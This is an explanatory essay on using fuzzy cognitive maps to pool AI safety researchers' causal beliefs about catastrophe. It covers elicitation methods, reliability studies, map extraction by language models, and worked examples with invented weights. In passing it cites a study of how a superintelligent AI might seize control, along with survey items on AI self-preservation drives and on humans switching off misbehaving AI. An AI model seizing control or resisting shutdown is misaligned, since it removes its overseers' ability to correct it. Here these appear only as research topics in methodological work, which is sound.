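# Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping as a Way to Pool Researchers' Causal Models of AI Risk

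## What a fuzzy cognitive map is and why it was proposed for AI risk

A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram of what someone believes causes what. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each has a number between −1 and +1 that shows whether the cause increases or decreases the effect, and how strongly. The arrows may form loops. Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, introduced the technique in 1986, building on diagrams that political scientists had drawn of policymakers' beliefs. It has since been used in medicine, engineering and policy analysis. Because each map can be written as a table of numbers, an analyst can average several people's maps into one. This makes the technique attractive for a field as divided as the study of AI risk, and a few writers on AI have suggested it or a similar method. Nobody appears to have published a fuzzy cognitive map that pools AI safety researchers' beliefs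 about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What probabilities leave out

The public usually encounters disagreement about AI risk as a set of probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports less extreme figures from a panel survey conducted in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 10% if AI capabilities advance rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if they advance slowly.

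Two researchers may both answer 10% for different reasons. If one fears that rival companies will skip safety tests and the other that a terrorist group will use AI to design a pathogen, they would want different measures taken. A researcher who answers 2% and another who answers 30% may also agree on nearly every cause and disagree about a single step.

The panel's written reasons contain a step of this kind. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules first. This is a fairly precise disagreement about a causal link. But written reasons are hard to combine without a common scale for how strongly each forecaster believes in the link and how much it changes the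 final forecast.

Field went after the underlying beliefs directly, on the ground that earlier surveys had not examined them. The survey went to 1,090 people, and 111 AI experts answered, rating their agreement with nine statements. Field then drew a network joining the statements whose ratings correlated most strongly. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AIs tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field reads the pattern as two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. (Only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from one Cambridge fellowship, so the relative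 size of the two camps means little.)

The network is suggestive, but its lines are correlations and have no direction. A line between two beliefs means that respondents who hold one tend to hold the other. The lines do not show what any respondent thinks would happen in the world if, say, competition between AI companies grew, so researchers have to ask about that directly.

### Concepts, arrows, weights and loops

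To draw a causal map, a researcher states what raises or lowers what, and by how much. A *concept* is anything that can rise or fall, such as racing between AI developers. An *arrow* is the claim that one concept directly raises or lowers another. Each arrow has a *weight*, a number whose sign shows whether the first concept raises or lowers the second and whose size shows how strongly.

Take an imaginary researcher, with invented weights, and three concepts: racing between AI developers, serious AI incidents, and binding safety regulation. She thinks that developers in a race test their systems less, so racing raises incidents (+0.7). Incidents push governments to act, so they raise regulation (+0.5). Regulation slows the race (−0.6). Her *weight matrix*, with causes as rows and effects as columns, looks like this:

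| Cause ↓ / Effect → | Racing | Incidents | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| **Incidents** | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Regulation** | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the top right corner records her view that racing leads to regulation only through incidents. A zero could also mean that she never considered the pair, and the matrix doesn't distinguish the two. The diagonal is for a concept's effects on itself, and she sees none. A matrix for three concepts has nine cells to fill, and one for twenty has four hundred. Three concepts are enough to show a loop, but to explain an estimate of catastrophe, her map would need at least a fourth, the catastrophe itself, with arrows leading into it.

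Her arrows lead from racing to incidents to regulation and back to racing. The signs along this path are plus, plus and minus, which multiply to minus, so she has drawn a *balancing loop*, in which more racing eventually produces the rules that restrain it. The forecasters who expected warning events to bring in protective rules seem to have had something similar in mind.

Suppose a second researcher accepts the first two arrows but expects developers to rush their models out before new rules take effect, so he gives the arrow from regulation to racing a weight of +0.3. The product of the three signs is now positive, which makes a *reinforcing loop*, where more racing leads to still more racing. The two researchers have a *sign disagreement* about one of the three arrows, and it reverses the behaviour of the whole system. A survey of their probabilities might not have revealed this disagreement.

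A loop needs only two concepts. In an example from *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019), a shark makes a pod of dolphins rest less, while a pod that rests more attracts sharks. An analyst can simulate such a map with an *update rule*, a formula that computes each concept's next value from the current values and the weights. The dolphin map then repeats a cycle in which the shark appears, the dolphins bunch together and flee, they tire, they rest, and the shark returns.

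### From signed maps to weighted ones

The earliest maps of this kind showed the sign of each causal link but not its strength. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1976) used them in *Structure of decision* to capture what decision makers said they believed about a problem. I. N. Gallhofer's review of the book, put online by VVSOR (2020), the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, describes the procedure. A coder breaks a document into simple assertions, each with a cause, a link and an effect, and marks the link as positive, negative or neutral. The causes are mostly policy options and the effects mostly goals. The coder then joins all the assertions into one graph, the "structure of the causal assertions of a person" about a policy domain. Where several assertions connect the same cause and effect, the coder merges them into one arrow. Gallhofer complains that the book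 never fully explains how, so combining arrows was already a problem in these early maps, even within a single speaker's statements.

Axelrod wanted to know whether policymakers act in line with their stated beliefs. A consistent policymaker should choose the option whose total effect on the desired outcome, traced along all the paths of the map, is positive. The book's cases include the deliberations of the British Eastern Committee in 1918 and the Syrian intervention in Jordan in 1970. Experts drew a map before the Jordan crisis, and a later comparison with a map of the real events showed what Gallhofer calls a striking correspondence. This is weak support for using such maps to forecast, because it is a single case and experts drew both maps.

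Gallhofer also noted that the choice rule gives no guidance when several options have a positive total effect. Signs alone also cannot show which effect is larger when an option helps a goal along one path and hurts it along another. Putting numbers on the arrows can solve both problems if the numbers are meaningful.

IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps* recounts that Kosko's 1986 paper replaced yes-or-no causal judgments with graded, numerical ones. He took these from fuzzy set theory, the mathematics of concepts that apply to a greater or lesser degree. His first published map was based on a 1982 newspaper editorial in which Henry Kissinger discussed peace in the Middle East. Its concepts included Islamic fundamentalism, Soviet imperialism and the strength of the Lebanese government. Like Axelrod's maps, it recorded an argument, and drawing it did not test whether Kissinger was right about Lebanon.

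### Why a weight is not a probability

Readers can mistake fuzzy values for probabilities because both use numbers between 0 and 1. Osoba and Kosko distinguish probability, which concerns whether an event occurs, from fuzziness, which concerns the degree to which it occurs. In a forecast of a 20% chance of light rain, the 20% is a probability and "light" is a matter of degree.

On the imaginary researcher's map, the +0.7 from racing to incidents means that racing strongly increases incidents, not that a race has a 70% chance of producing one. The values that concepts take when somebody runs the map are not probabilities either. If a concept labelled "AI catastrophe" settles at 0.8, that does not mean a catastrophe is 80% likely.

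Osoba and Kosko give reasons why the weights cannot simply be read as conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of the effect given the cause. Weights can be negative, unlike probabilities. Conditional probabilities also cannot be chained by multiplication. Let A be "the next AI summit meets in Paris", B "it meets in Delhi" and C "it produces a treaty". The summit cannot meet in both cities, so P(B|A) is zero, and so is the product P(B|A) × P(C|B). Yet a treaty may be quite likely if the summit meets in Paris. The example shows that multiplying probabilities along a single path of a map can give the wrong answer. It does not count against probabilistic models in general, because a proper calculation also includes the routes from A to C that bypass B.

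The main models of that kind are *Bayesian networks*, the natural alternative to fuzzy maps for this job. A Bayesian network is also a diagram of arrows, but each variable has a table giving its probability under every combination of its direct causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, where a fuzzy map needs three weights. The extra numbers let the network produce real probabilities and let users infer the likely causes of an observed effect. Osoba and Kosko concede that fuzzy maps do neither well. A fuzzy map's output is a pattern, such as the dolphins' cycle, and a user may have to try a wide range of starting points to find out what could have produced a given outcome.

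A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops. Its arrows must form a directed acyclic graph (the "DAG" in Osoba and Kosko's title), in which no path leads back to its starting point. This rules out the loop from racing through incidents and regulation back to racing. A modeller can work around the restriction by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, but this makes the model much larger.

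The ban on loops matters more when several people contribute. One expert may hold that investment drives progress in AI capabilities, and another that progress draws in investment. Each view can be drawn as a valid Bayesian network, but combining the two creates a loop, so the result is no longer a Bayesian network. Fuzzy maps allow loops, so any two can be combined into another fuzzy map. Kosko makes this argument for his own invention, but it follows from simple graph theory and does not depend on his judgment. It is probably the best reason to consider the technique for AI risk, where so many arguments concern races, backlashes and other feedback loops. However, a fuzzy map cannot produce the kind of figure the surveys began with, no matter how many experts contribute to it.

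### Proposals to use the technique on AI

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) brought fuzzy cognitive maps into the discussion of human-level AI (HLAI) after an earlier attempt at a roadmap had failed. In 2009, a workshop gathered 13 experts, all of whom worked mainly on human-level AI, to agree on milestones between the AI of the day and that goal. The participants agreed on very little and tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. The workshop produced no roadmap, only a looser layout of seven scenarios, including video-game learning, preschool learning and a test of general employment, on a grid whose axes came from theories of child development. The organisers compared human-level AI to a mountain with many routes to the summit. By Gruetzemacher and Paradice's count, progress in games and language had arguably overtaken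 more than half of the layout by 2019.

They proposed drawing the routes as a directed graph, using techniques from scenario planning. One candidate was fuzzy cognitive mapping, which can combine experts' subjective knowledge with economic and technological indicators. But the paper suggests only that such maps could perhaps be adapted to the task, and in a footnote they prefer scenario network mapping, a workshop method in which about twenty people build up a web of 30 to 50 scenarios over several days. The paper also covers only how people might build human-level AI, not how it might go wrong.

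The best evidence Gruetzemacher and Paradice offer for the new techniques is the failure of the 2009 workshop. This is weak support, because it shows only that one method failed once, with 13 people. Experts who favor their own approach in a roadmap would presumably favor it in a causal map too. Pooling separate maps does remove one obstacle, since the experts don't have to agree before anyone records their views.

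Four years later, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended causal mapping for assessing AI risk. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, they reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including causal mapping, for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In causal mapping, a group lists events that bear on a problem, clusters them, draws arrows between them, and then looks for central events and feedback loops. They think it is particularly helpful for understanding competitive dynamics between companies, and they note that mapping software allows anonymous participation, which might let experts from rival firms work on one map.

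Koessler and Schuett mention the fuzzy variant briefly. They list the lack of likelihoods as a limitation of causal mapping, then add that fuzzy causal mapping can be quantified, though people do not typically use the technique that way. The fuzzy variant supplies strengths of influence, not the missing likelihoods. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a later catalogue for writers of AI standards, includes causal mapping among its risk assessment techniques but omits the fuzzy variant.

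As of December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web found no completed fuzzy cognitive map pooled from AI safety researchers, though an unpublished one may exist. Some of the nearest published work maps causes without pooling researchers' separate maps. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) takes its structure from the published literature and sets out how an AI far beyond human intelligence might seize control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe step by step from hazard to harm, as its authors see them. Cremer and Whittlestone's 2021 causal graphs cover milestones on the way to transformative AI.

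Other work pools many experts' judgments without mapping causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on probability, severity and several other scales over three rounds of questions in late 2025. Judging by that turnout, finding willing experts is not the main obstacle to a pooled map, although filling in a matrix with hundreds of cells is much more work than rating risks on a scale.

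## Drawing one researcher's causal model

A researcher usually draws her map as circles and arrows on a sheet of paper, and an interviewer later copies it into a weight matrix, so she doesn't have to fill in hundreds of cells herself. The process takes an hour or two and involves many small choices, some of them the interviewer's, that can change the map a good deal.

### From a question to a finished map

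One of the fuller accounts of the procedure is Özesmi's *Ecosystems in the Mind*, which covers the Kizilirmak Delta, a wetland on Turkey's Black Sea coast where villagers were resisting plans for a national park. Özesmi analysed 31 maps, collected in the summers of 1997 and 1998, of how people there thought the delta worked. Villagers supplied 15 of the maps, staff of conservation groups and other NGOs supplied 7, government officials 7, and owners of holiday homes 2.

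Before interviewing anyone, Özesmi drew a map of his own beliefs so that he would notice if he steered people towards it. Interviewers on AI risk would have at least as much reason to do this, since they will probably lean towards one of the two world views that Field found.

Each interview opened with the broad question "What are the most important variables (concepts) in the Kizilirmak Delta". The wording of the opening question matters because researchers asked "What could lead AI to cause a catastrophe?" may list only dangers and leave out whatever reduces them. Asking "What raises or lowers the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100?" would prompt them to list both. The interviewer also has to define "catastrophe", as the 2026 panel survey did.

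People then listed concepts until they had nothing to add. A concept must be something that can rise or fall, such as "the capability of AI systems" rather than "AI". Neutral names also help, because if one researcher writes "safeguards" and another writes "lack of safeguards", they will put opposite signs on the same belief.

Some people stop after naming the obvious causes. Laukkanen's method, from management research, addresses this by giving people a starting topic and asking for its causes and effects, then for the causes of those causes and the effects of those effects, according to a summary by Causal Map, which makes causal mapping software. For AI risk, the interviewer could start from the catastrophe and work backwards through its causes.

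Özesmi next wrote the concepts in circles on a sheet of paper, and people drew arrows between them, marking each with a plus or a minus. They could still add concepts at this stage. The interviewer's main job here is to check that each arrow is direct. Suppose a researcher draws an arrow from racing to the risk of catastrophe and explains that racing speeds up AI capability, which is dangerous. That influence runs through capability, so if the map already has arrows from racing to capability and from capability to risk, the arrow from racing to risk counts it twice.

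People gave the strength of each arrow as a number between −1 and 1, or in words: strong, medium or low. Someone has to turn the words into numbers, for instance 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for strong. The even spacing is a convention, since a person who calls one influence "medium" and another "low" hasn't said that the first is twice as strong.

People also use such scales very differently. When Klintwall, Bellander and Cervin piloted a questionnaire on the causes of psychological problems, some respondents rated nearly every problem as 100% caused by every other. To correct this, they made respondents divide 100% among the causes of each problem, as described in *Perceived Causal Problem Networks* (2021). This makes answers easier to compare, but it prevents a researcher from recording that one effect has several strong causes.

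Each interview in the delta ended when the person was satisfied with the map. Interviews took an hour and a half on average, and the longest took four hours. The average map had 19 concepts and 28 arrows, about one in twelve of the 342 possible arrows (19 × 18). Most of the zeros in the matrices are therefore probably pairs the person never considered, rather than links they considered and rejected.

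### Three researchers, three maps

In this example, three imaginary AI researchers draw maps with the same five concepts. *Racing* is how hard AI developers compete to be first. *Capability* is what the most advanced AI systems can do. *Safeguards* are the measures that keep those systems under control. *Regulation* is binding rules for developers. *Risk of catastrophe* ("Risk" for short) is how dangerous the situation is. The weights are invented, and a dash means the researcher drew no arrow.

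| Arrow | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → Capability | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Capability → Racing | +0.6 | – | – |
| Capability → Safeguards | −0.6 | – | +0.6 |
| Capability → Risk | +0.6 | +0.6 | – |
| Safeguards → Risk | −0.6 | – | −0.9 |
| Risk → Regulation | – | +0.6 | – |
| Regulation → Racing | – | −0.6 | – |

Researcher 1 thinks that competition and progress reinforce each other, and that AI systems are becoming too capable for the measures meant to control them. The arrows between Racing and Capability form a reinforcing loop.

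Researcher 2 also thinks capable AI is dangerous, but expects governments to respond to growing danger with rules that slow the race. Those four arrows form a balancing loop.

Researcher 3's map has no loop. The researcher expects capable AI to do safety research, so in the map progress strengthens the safeguards, which greatly reduce the risk.

Only the arrow from Racing to Capability appears in all three maps. Researchers 1 and 3 disagree about whether Capability increases or decreases Safeguards.

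An interviewer who reads each map back to its author can catch problems the author would miss by looking at the drawing. On Researcher 3's map, racing raises capability, capability raises safeguards, and safeguards lower risk, so the map implies that more racing lowers risk. If Researcher 3 doesn't believe that, an arrow is probably missing, most likely the one from Capability to Risk that both colleagues drew. In this example, Researcher 3 accepts the conclusion and leaves the map unchanged. As with any zero, the dash could mean either that Researcher 3 rejects the direct arrow or that they never considered it.

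Researcher 2's map links Risk directly to Regulation, but governments don't regulate a danger that nobody has noticed. A careful interviewer would suggest adding a sixth concept between the two, such as public concern about AI. The sign disagreement also needs a follow-up question. Researchers 1 and 3 may not disagree, because Researcher 1 may use "safeguards" to mean testing before release while Researcher 3 uses it to mean technical methods for controlling AI.

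### Free lists, fixed lists and questionnaires

The example gave all three researchers the same five concepts, but people who choose their own pick different concepts and name them differently. In the delta, Özesmi had 136 concepts, which he condensed into 12 broader ones, guided partly by themes that people had raised and partly by academic theories of ecosystem management. *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* describes a similar step for interviews with managers, in which the researcher interprets each manager's words and translates them into standard concepts so that the maps can be compared.

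This step gives the analyst a lot of power, though a study with free lists probably can't avoid it. On AI risk, the analyst would have to decide whether "loss of control", "misaligned goals" and "AI systems seeking power" are one concept or three. Some researchers who have spent years separating these ideas would disagree with the decision.

The alternative is to give everyone the same list. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* tested this with 30 fishers on the Tanzanian shore of Lake Victoria, where stocks of Nile perch had been falling. Each fisher first answered open interview questions about the causes, then built a map on a tablet from 15 pictures of possible causes, joining them with arrows of three widths. The team drew up the list from 67 earlier interviews, keeping every cause that at least three people mentioned and dropping 12 others.

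The fishers named 3.7 causes on average in the interview and put 8.9 on the tablet map. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (2021) reports that 78% of the causes and 55% of the arrows from the interviews reappeared on the tablet, and presents this as a sign that both methods capture the same beliefs. The 78% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fisher who picked 9 of the 15 pictures at random would, on average, include 60% of the causes he had named earlier.

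Interviewees also named causes that the tablet could not record, such as fishing by foreigners in Tanzanian waters, which came up six times. A fixed list of concepts for AI risk would have the same gap, which would matter most for researchers with unusual theories of how things go wrong. Blank cards for extra concepts would help, although the analyst would again have to match some of them by hand.

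Interviews are also an imperfect standard, because the results depend partly on who codes them. Two people who coded the fishers' transcripts agreed on 72.7% of their coding before they discussed the differences. The fishers also said so little about the strength of each cause that the team left strength out of the comparison, so an interviewer who wants weights has to ask for them.

A questionnaire can go further than a fixed list by asking about every possible arrow. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004), in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared this pairwise method with freehand drawing. The pairwise questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found the task harder and less engaging, and they thought the maps represented their views less well.

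That last finding counts against the extra detail, since some of the added arrows may exist only because the researcher was asked about them. One clear advantage of the pairwise method is that a zero records an actual answer. Five concepts need only 20 questions, which is easy, but nineteen need 342, which takes nearly an hour at ten seconds each.

A compromise seems better for AI researchers, in which they draw their maps freehand using concepts from a shared list, and the interviewer then asks each of them only about arrows that a colleague drew and they did not. In the example, this means two questions for Researcher 1, three for Researcher 2 and four for Researcher 3, instead of 20 each. The answers would settle whether Researcher 3 rejects the arrow from Capability to Risk. The shared list could come from a round of open interviews, as it did at Lake Victoria, though it would be safer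 to keep concepts that only one or two people mention.

### Belief or product of the interview?

A researcher may work out her causal model as she draws it, though these procedures assume that she already has one in her head and that the interview copies it onto paper. To explain why the tablet maps contained more than twice as many causes, the Lake Victoria team suggests that the fishers may have felt obliged to use many of the pictures, or may have built their models on the spot.

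The team also suggests that the interview, which always came before the tablet, might have started the fishers thinking about causes. The tablet's list is a more likely explanation, because another 185 fishers in the team's second study used the tablet without an interview and included even more causes, 11 of the 15 on average. According to the Lake Victoria team, *Eliciting mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2014) found no difference in complexity between interviews and drawn diagrams when people supplied their own concepts for both.

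Interviewers can also influence the map. Despite extensive training, the research assistants at Lake Victoria asked leading questions, such as whether fishers had become "more aware" or had been "forced to comply". The team discarded the direct answers to such questions. Readers of a written map of AI risk couldn't tell whether an interviewer had suggested an arrow, which is a good reason to record the interviews.

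The most direct way to test whether a map reflects a settled belief is to have the same person draw it again. If it does, the second map should look like the first. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI researchers, but psychologists have done it with other groups.

In Klintwall and colleagues' study, 231 people with symptoms of depression chose between 7 and 15 of their own problems from a list, such as poor sleep or worrying. For each problem they picked up to three of the others as causes and said how much each contributed. They then answered the causal questions again in the same sitting, about the same problems. The average correlation between the two rounds was only 0.53 for individual arrows. For a measure of how much each problem drives the others, it was 0.81. Klintwall and colleagues think that people kept naming the same problems as strong causes but changed their minds about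 what those problems caused. (The measure also includes how severe each problem is, which probably makes it more stable.)

If two researchers held exactly the same beliefs and each drew one map with a method this noisy, their arrows would correlate at only about 0.53. Much of the apparent disagreement between researchers could therefore be noise. A study of AI researchers should have at least some of them draw their maps twice, to learn how much two maps must differ before the difference reflects real disagreement.

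Consistent arrows may still be wrong. In *Beyond symptom severity*, Vogel and Jungmann (2026) used a similar questionnaire about the problems of 361 children, teenagers and young adults, and followed them for 12 weeks. After accounting for symptom severity and the number of problems chosen, they found that the pattern of arrows added little to predictions of how the young people would fare.

Klintwall and colleagues kept the list of concepts fixed for the second round and repeated the questions almost at once. Gros, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive-affective maps (CAMs) as measurement tool*, instead asked 62 people to freely draw a map of their thoughts and feelings about universal basic income, and to draw another 7 to 24 days later. On average, 52% of the concepts reappeared in the same or similar words. Numerical features of the maps were more stable, with correlations of up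 to 0.78. These maps record feelings as well as beliefs, so the figures may not apply exactly to fuzzy cognitive maps.

AI safety researchers have usually thought about their subject for much longer than most people have thought about basic income, so their maps may be more stable, but this is an untested guess. Averaging many maps can cancel out random changes from one drawing to the next, but it cannot remove a bias that every interview shares, such as a concept missing from everyone's list.

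### Maps that language models extract from text

Researchers have already written down much of what they believe about AI risk. If a language model could turn a researcher's papers into a map, interviews would be unnecessary. Axelrod's coders turned texts into maps by hand in the 1970s, and Özesmi coded four of his officials' maps from interview transcripts. How well a language model can do this is a newer question.

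Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, tried it on an article about AI, "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution", which Henry Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher for the Wall Street Journal. The language model goes through the text in three passes, each with its own instructions:

1. It lists every noun and noun phrase, and replaces pronouns with whatever they refer to.
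2. It keeps only the nouns that name something that can rise or fall and that have a causal link to another such noun. These become the concepts.
3. It takes every pair of concepts, looks for a verb that links them, and sets the sign and weight of the arrow from that verb. It has to quote the passage that supports each arrow.

The quotations are the most useful part of the design because a reader can use them to check each arrow against the article. The finished map includes a balancing loop in which more human cognition leads to more human interaction with AI, which in turn reduces human cognition.

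The number of concepts depended on the model and the instructions. Guided through the three passes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 concepts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 20. Given a simple request instead, they found 12 and 24. When Panda and colleagues merged the two guided maps, the merged map had 24 concepts, so the two can have had only 11 in common (15 + 20 − 24). Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may also answer the same request differently on different runs.

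They do not report an accuracy rate, and they compared Gemini with only one person, on one paragraph. Gemini drew five concepts and six arrows from it, and the person drew four concepts and five arrows. When they ran both maps, the four shared concepts settled into the same repeating cycle, which is encouraging but limited evidence of Gemini's accuracy.

Measuring accuracy requires deciding when two arrows are the same. If a person writes "turbine structures → blue mussels" and a model writes "turbines → mussel populations", an exact comparison counts the model's arrow as wrong. Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, looked for scores that allow for such differences. They assembled 318 short passages about topics such as offshore wind farms and food aid. For 20 of these, people compared pairs of human-made and machine-made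 maps and picked the better one, which gave a ranking to test the scores against.

Exact matching had almost no relation to the human rankings, with a correlation of 0.016. The best of the new scores reached 0.415. It treats two concepts as the same if their wording is similar enough, and gives partial credit to an arrow that joins the right concepts with the wrong sign. The formula is

(2*T* + *P*) / (2*T* + *P* + *F* + *M*)

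where *T* is the number of correct arrows, *P* the number with only the sign wrong, *F* the number of false arrows and *M* the number of missed ones.

This formula is too lenient for maps of AI risk. If a model finds every arrow but gets every sign wrong, *T*, *F* and *M* are all zero, and the score is *P*/*P*, a perfect 1. Yet one wrong sign, on the arrow from Regulation to Racing, would turn Researcher 2's balancing loop into a reinforcing one. Much of the improvement over exact matching came from this leniency, since without partial credit no score's correlation with the human rankings exceeded 0.152. The raters' instructions help to explain this, because they listed eight criteria in order of priority and put the correct sign last.

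The most useful accuracy figures come from a validation study by Causal Map (2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract causal claims from three sources in an evaluation of a farming and nutrition programme, about 15 pages with 163 statements. People then checked whether each link had the right cause and effect, ran in the right direction, and came from a real, non-hypothetical causal claim. Of the 180 links the model found without being given a list of concepts, 84% passed every check. With a partial list from earlier human coding, it found 172 links, and 87% passed.

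At 84%, a map with 28 arrows would contain four or five faulty ones, which its author could correct in a few minutes. But the study's task was easier than producing a fuzzy cognitive map. Causal Map did not code the strength of the links or record their signs separately, and it describes the material as relatively easy and the rating as informal. The study also gives no firm figure for how many links the model missed, because people disagree about how finely to divide a text into claims.

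The model was also instructed to ignore hypothetical statements, which makes sense for interviews about a farming programme that has already happened. But nearly every important claim in writing on AI catastrophe is hypothetical, so the instruction would have to be dropped, and the 84% might not hold without it.

All three projects used older models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But even an accurate map of a paper shows only the argument in the paper, which may be narrower than what its author believes. An author writes to make a case, and leaves out doubts as well as causal premises that seem too obvious to state.

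The most sensible way to use a language model is probably to have it draft a map from a researcher's writing, with a quotation for each arrow, and then let the researcher correct it. Researchers might accept arrows they would not have drawn themselves, much as the fishers used pictures of causes they had not mentioned. A small trial could measure this by giving half the researchers a draft and the other half a blank sheet.

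## What a weight means and how a map is run

A finished map records what a researcher thinks each cause does to its direct effects. If the map has several paths and a loop or two, the researcher may not know what those beliefs imply together, so an analyst *runs* the map to find out. She gives each concept a starting value, calculates how the values spread along the arrows, and stops when they settle or begin to repeat. With five concepts, this takes a few minutes on a calculator. Interpreting the result is harder because it depends on what the researcher meant by each weight and on a mathematical function that the analyst chooses.

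### The update rule

To get a concept's next value, the analyst multiplies the current value of each of its causes by the weight of the connecting arrow and adds up the products. She then applies a function *f* that keeps the total within bounds:

C<sub>j</sub>(t+1) = *f*( Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>i</sub>(t) × w<sub>ij</sub> )

Here C<sub>i</sub>(t) is the value of concept *i* at step *t*, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of the arrow from *i* to *j*. She updates all the concepts at once and then repeats the calculation with the new values. The usual choices of *f* are these:

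| *f* | What it does to the total *x* | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| On/off | Gives 1 if *x* is above a threshold, usually zero, and 0 otherwise | 0 or 1 |
| Clipped-linear | Leaves *x* alone, but cuts it off at −1 and 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Tanh | Bends *x* along an S-shaped curve through zero: (e<sup>x</sup> − e<sup>−x</sup>) / (e<sup>x</sup> + e<sup>−x</sup>) | −1 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | Bends *x* along an S-shaped curve through 0.5: 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λx</sup>), where λ sets the steepness | 0 to 1 |

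*FCMpy* (2021), which describes a software package for fuzzy maps, lists two variants of the rule. One adds each concept's current value to its total, which gives the concept a memory. The other, the rescaled rule, does the same but first converts every value *v* to 2*v* − 1, so that 0.5 counts as neutral.

If the values stop changing, the map has reached a *fixed point*. If it returns to the same state every *K* steps, it has reached a *limit cycle*. An on/off map always ends in one or the other. Five on/off concepts have only 32 combinations of values (2<sup>5</sup>), so a run must eventually return to an earlier combination, and from there it repeats. With a smooth function such as tanh, the values may also keep changing without any pattern, according to *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021).

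An analyst can ask a what-if question by holding one concept at a fixed value while the others adjust. Osoba and Kosko call this clamping. When they hold the shark on in their dolphin map, instead of letting it come and go, the map settles into a three-step cycle in which the dolphins never rest.

### Running the three maps

Suppose AI systems become far more capable and stay that way. What happens to Risk on each of the three imaginary researchers' maps? In this run *f* is clipped-linear, and every concept starts at zero, which stands for the situation today. The analyst then holds Capability at 1, the largest rise under consideration. Researcher 1's map settles in two steps:

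| Step | Racing | Capability | Safeguards | Regulation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.96 |

At step 1, Capability raises Racing and Risk by 0.6 each and lowers Safeguards by 0.6. Safeguards don't affect Risk yet because they were at zero when the step began. At step 2, the lower Safeguards also raise Risk, which becomes (0.6 × 1) + (−0.6 × −0.6) = 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96.

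On Researcher 2's map, Risk reaches 0.60 at step 1 and stays there. Regulation rises to 0.36 at step 2, and Racing falls to −0.22 at step 3. On Researcher 3's map, Capability raises Safeguards to 0.60, which then lowers Risk to −0.54.

These values are changes relative to today, on a unitless scale. They are not probabilities, which cannot be negative like Researcher 3's −0.54. Knight, Lloyd and Penn (2014) argue in *Linear and sigmoidal fuzzy cognitive maps* that only the order of the final values is meaningful, since the weights began as words such as "weak" and "strong". Szwed (2015) reports in *Combining Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Discrete Random Variables* that when he used fuzzy maps to rate security risks in computer systems, he had no obvious way to decide whether a result of 0.12 was low, medium or high.

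Holding Capability at 1 also stops both loops in the example from affecting Risk, because both pass through Capability and a concept that the analyst holds fixed can't respond to anything. In Researcher 2's map, governments still pass rules and slow the race, but this doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

To let the loops affect Capability, the analyst can instead add a constant push to its total at each step. With a push of 0.5, Risk settles at 0.92 on Researcher 1's map. If the analyst deletes the arrow from Racing back to Capability, Risk settles at 0.48, so the reinforcing loop nearly doubles the effect. On Researcher 2's map, the balancing loop reduces Risk from 0.30 to 0.27. An analyst who only held concepts in place would miss this difference between the two researchers.

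### How the choice of *f* changes the answer

The researchers never chose *f*, and most of them would have no opinion about it. Here is where Risk settles under different functions, again with Capability held at 1, and with λ = 1 for the sigmoid:

| Rule | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped-linear | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| Tanh | 0.73 | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| On/off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
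| Sigmoid | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

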